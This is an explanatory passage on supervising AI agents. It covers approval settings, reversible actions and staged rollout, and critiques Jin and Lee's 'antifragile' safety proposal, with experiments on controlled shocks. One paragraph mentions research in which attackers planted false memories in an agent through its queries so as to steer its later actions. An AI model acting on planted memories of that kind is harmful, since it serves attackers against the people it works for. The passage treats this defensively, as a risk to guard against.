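Many products let users decide which actions an agent can take freely, which need approval and which are forbidden. Because people tire of approving every step, Anthropic also lets them approve a whole plan at the start. This suits routine work, but a plan can't cover situations nobody expected. People use step-by-step approval less as they gain experience. New users of Anthropic's coding agent approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they may be changing how they supervise it, not just supervising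 it less.

Making actions reversible gives people time to notice a mistake. An agent can move files to a holding folder instead of deleting them, or delay an email for ten minutes. Backups help only if the agent can't reach them. Some actions, such as publishing a secret, can't be made reversible, so the only protection is to withhold permission or require approval.

Staged release also limits how many copies can fail together, but a short trial can miss rare events. If a company with 3,000 cars tries new software on 30 of them for two weeks, an event that happens once a year has about a 4% chance of occurring in that time. The whole fleet will probably be running the new software when the event occurs.

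### Should systems improve through shocks?

Fallbacks and limits help a system survive a surprise. Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position: AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*, argue that a system should also become better prepared for the next one. They call this "antifragile", Taleb's term for things that improve when exposed to shocks. A robust system only withstands a shock, and a resilient one only recovers from it.

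They measure this by the gap between the best possible policy and the one that looks best to developers with an imperfect picture of the world. If $V$ is the true value of a policy, the gap after update $t$ is

$$\Delta(t)=V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_t)$$

In simplified form, a system is antifragile if the running average of the gap, taken over all updates so far, falls as updates continue, and fragile if it rises. Gaps of 10, 8 and 6 give running averages of 10, 9 and 8, so that system is antifragile.

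The definition has weaknesses. If the next gap is 7, the average still falls, to 7.75, although the system has just got worse. The average would also fall if engineers improved the system steadily without any shocks, so a falling average doesn't show that shocks helped. Calculating the gap exactly also requires knowing the best policy for the real world, which nobody does, so Jin and Lee suggest estimating it from simulations and stress tests.

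Jin and Lee also claim that black swans are inevitable, which is more than they prove. They prove that in any setting with at least three states and two steps, someone could have a mistaken picture of the world that leads to disaster, but not that every real system contains such a mistake. For the rest of the argument, they rely on the history of AI security, in which attackers have repeatedly found methods that researchers had thought impractical.

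Their practical advice is more cautious than the word "antifragile" suggests. In addition to ordinary safeguards, they want developers to expose systems to rare events in simulations or small trials where failures are recoverable, keep testing after release, and share their findings, perhaps in a public register of AI vulnerabilities.

Singh and colleagues found some evidence that controlled shocks during training can help. They trained a small model on 8,000 ordinary tasks, and it solved 11.1% of new tasks with changed surroundings. When they replaced half of the training tasks with changed versions of the other half, it solved 29.5%, and did slightly better on ordinary tasks too. On a harder set of changed tasks, its score rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%. The same software generated the changes for training and testing, so the experiment can't show how well the model would handle a different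 kind of surprise.

Learning directly from events during use is riskier. An attacker can stage the events, and Pan and colleagues cite research in which attackers planted false memories in an agent just by sending it queries. Those memories could later steer the agent's actions. A system that keeps learning also changes after engineers have tested it. If an agent handles 1,000 tasks a day and changes itself every night, even a day without failures cannot show, with 95% confidence, that the current version's failure rate is below about three in 1,000.

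Pan and colleagues would therefore treat every lasting change that a system makes to itself as a repair that engineers must record and test again. This fits Jin and Lee's proposal if the system learns between versions, with people collecting incidents, retraining it and testing it before release. The old version remains exposed to a newly discovered danger until the new one is ready, so fallbacks and permission limits have to cover the delay.
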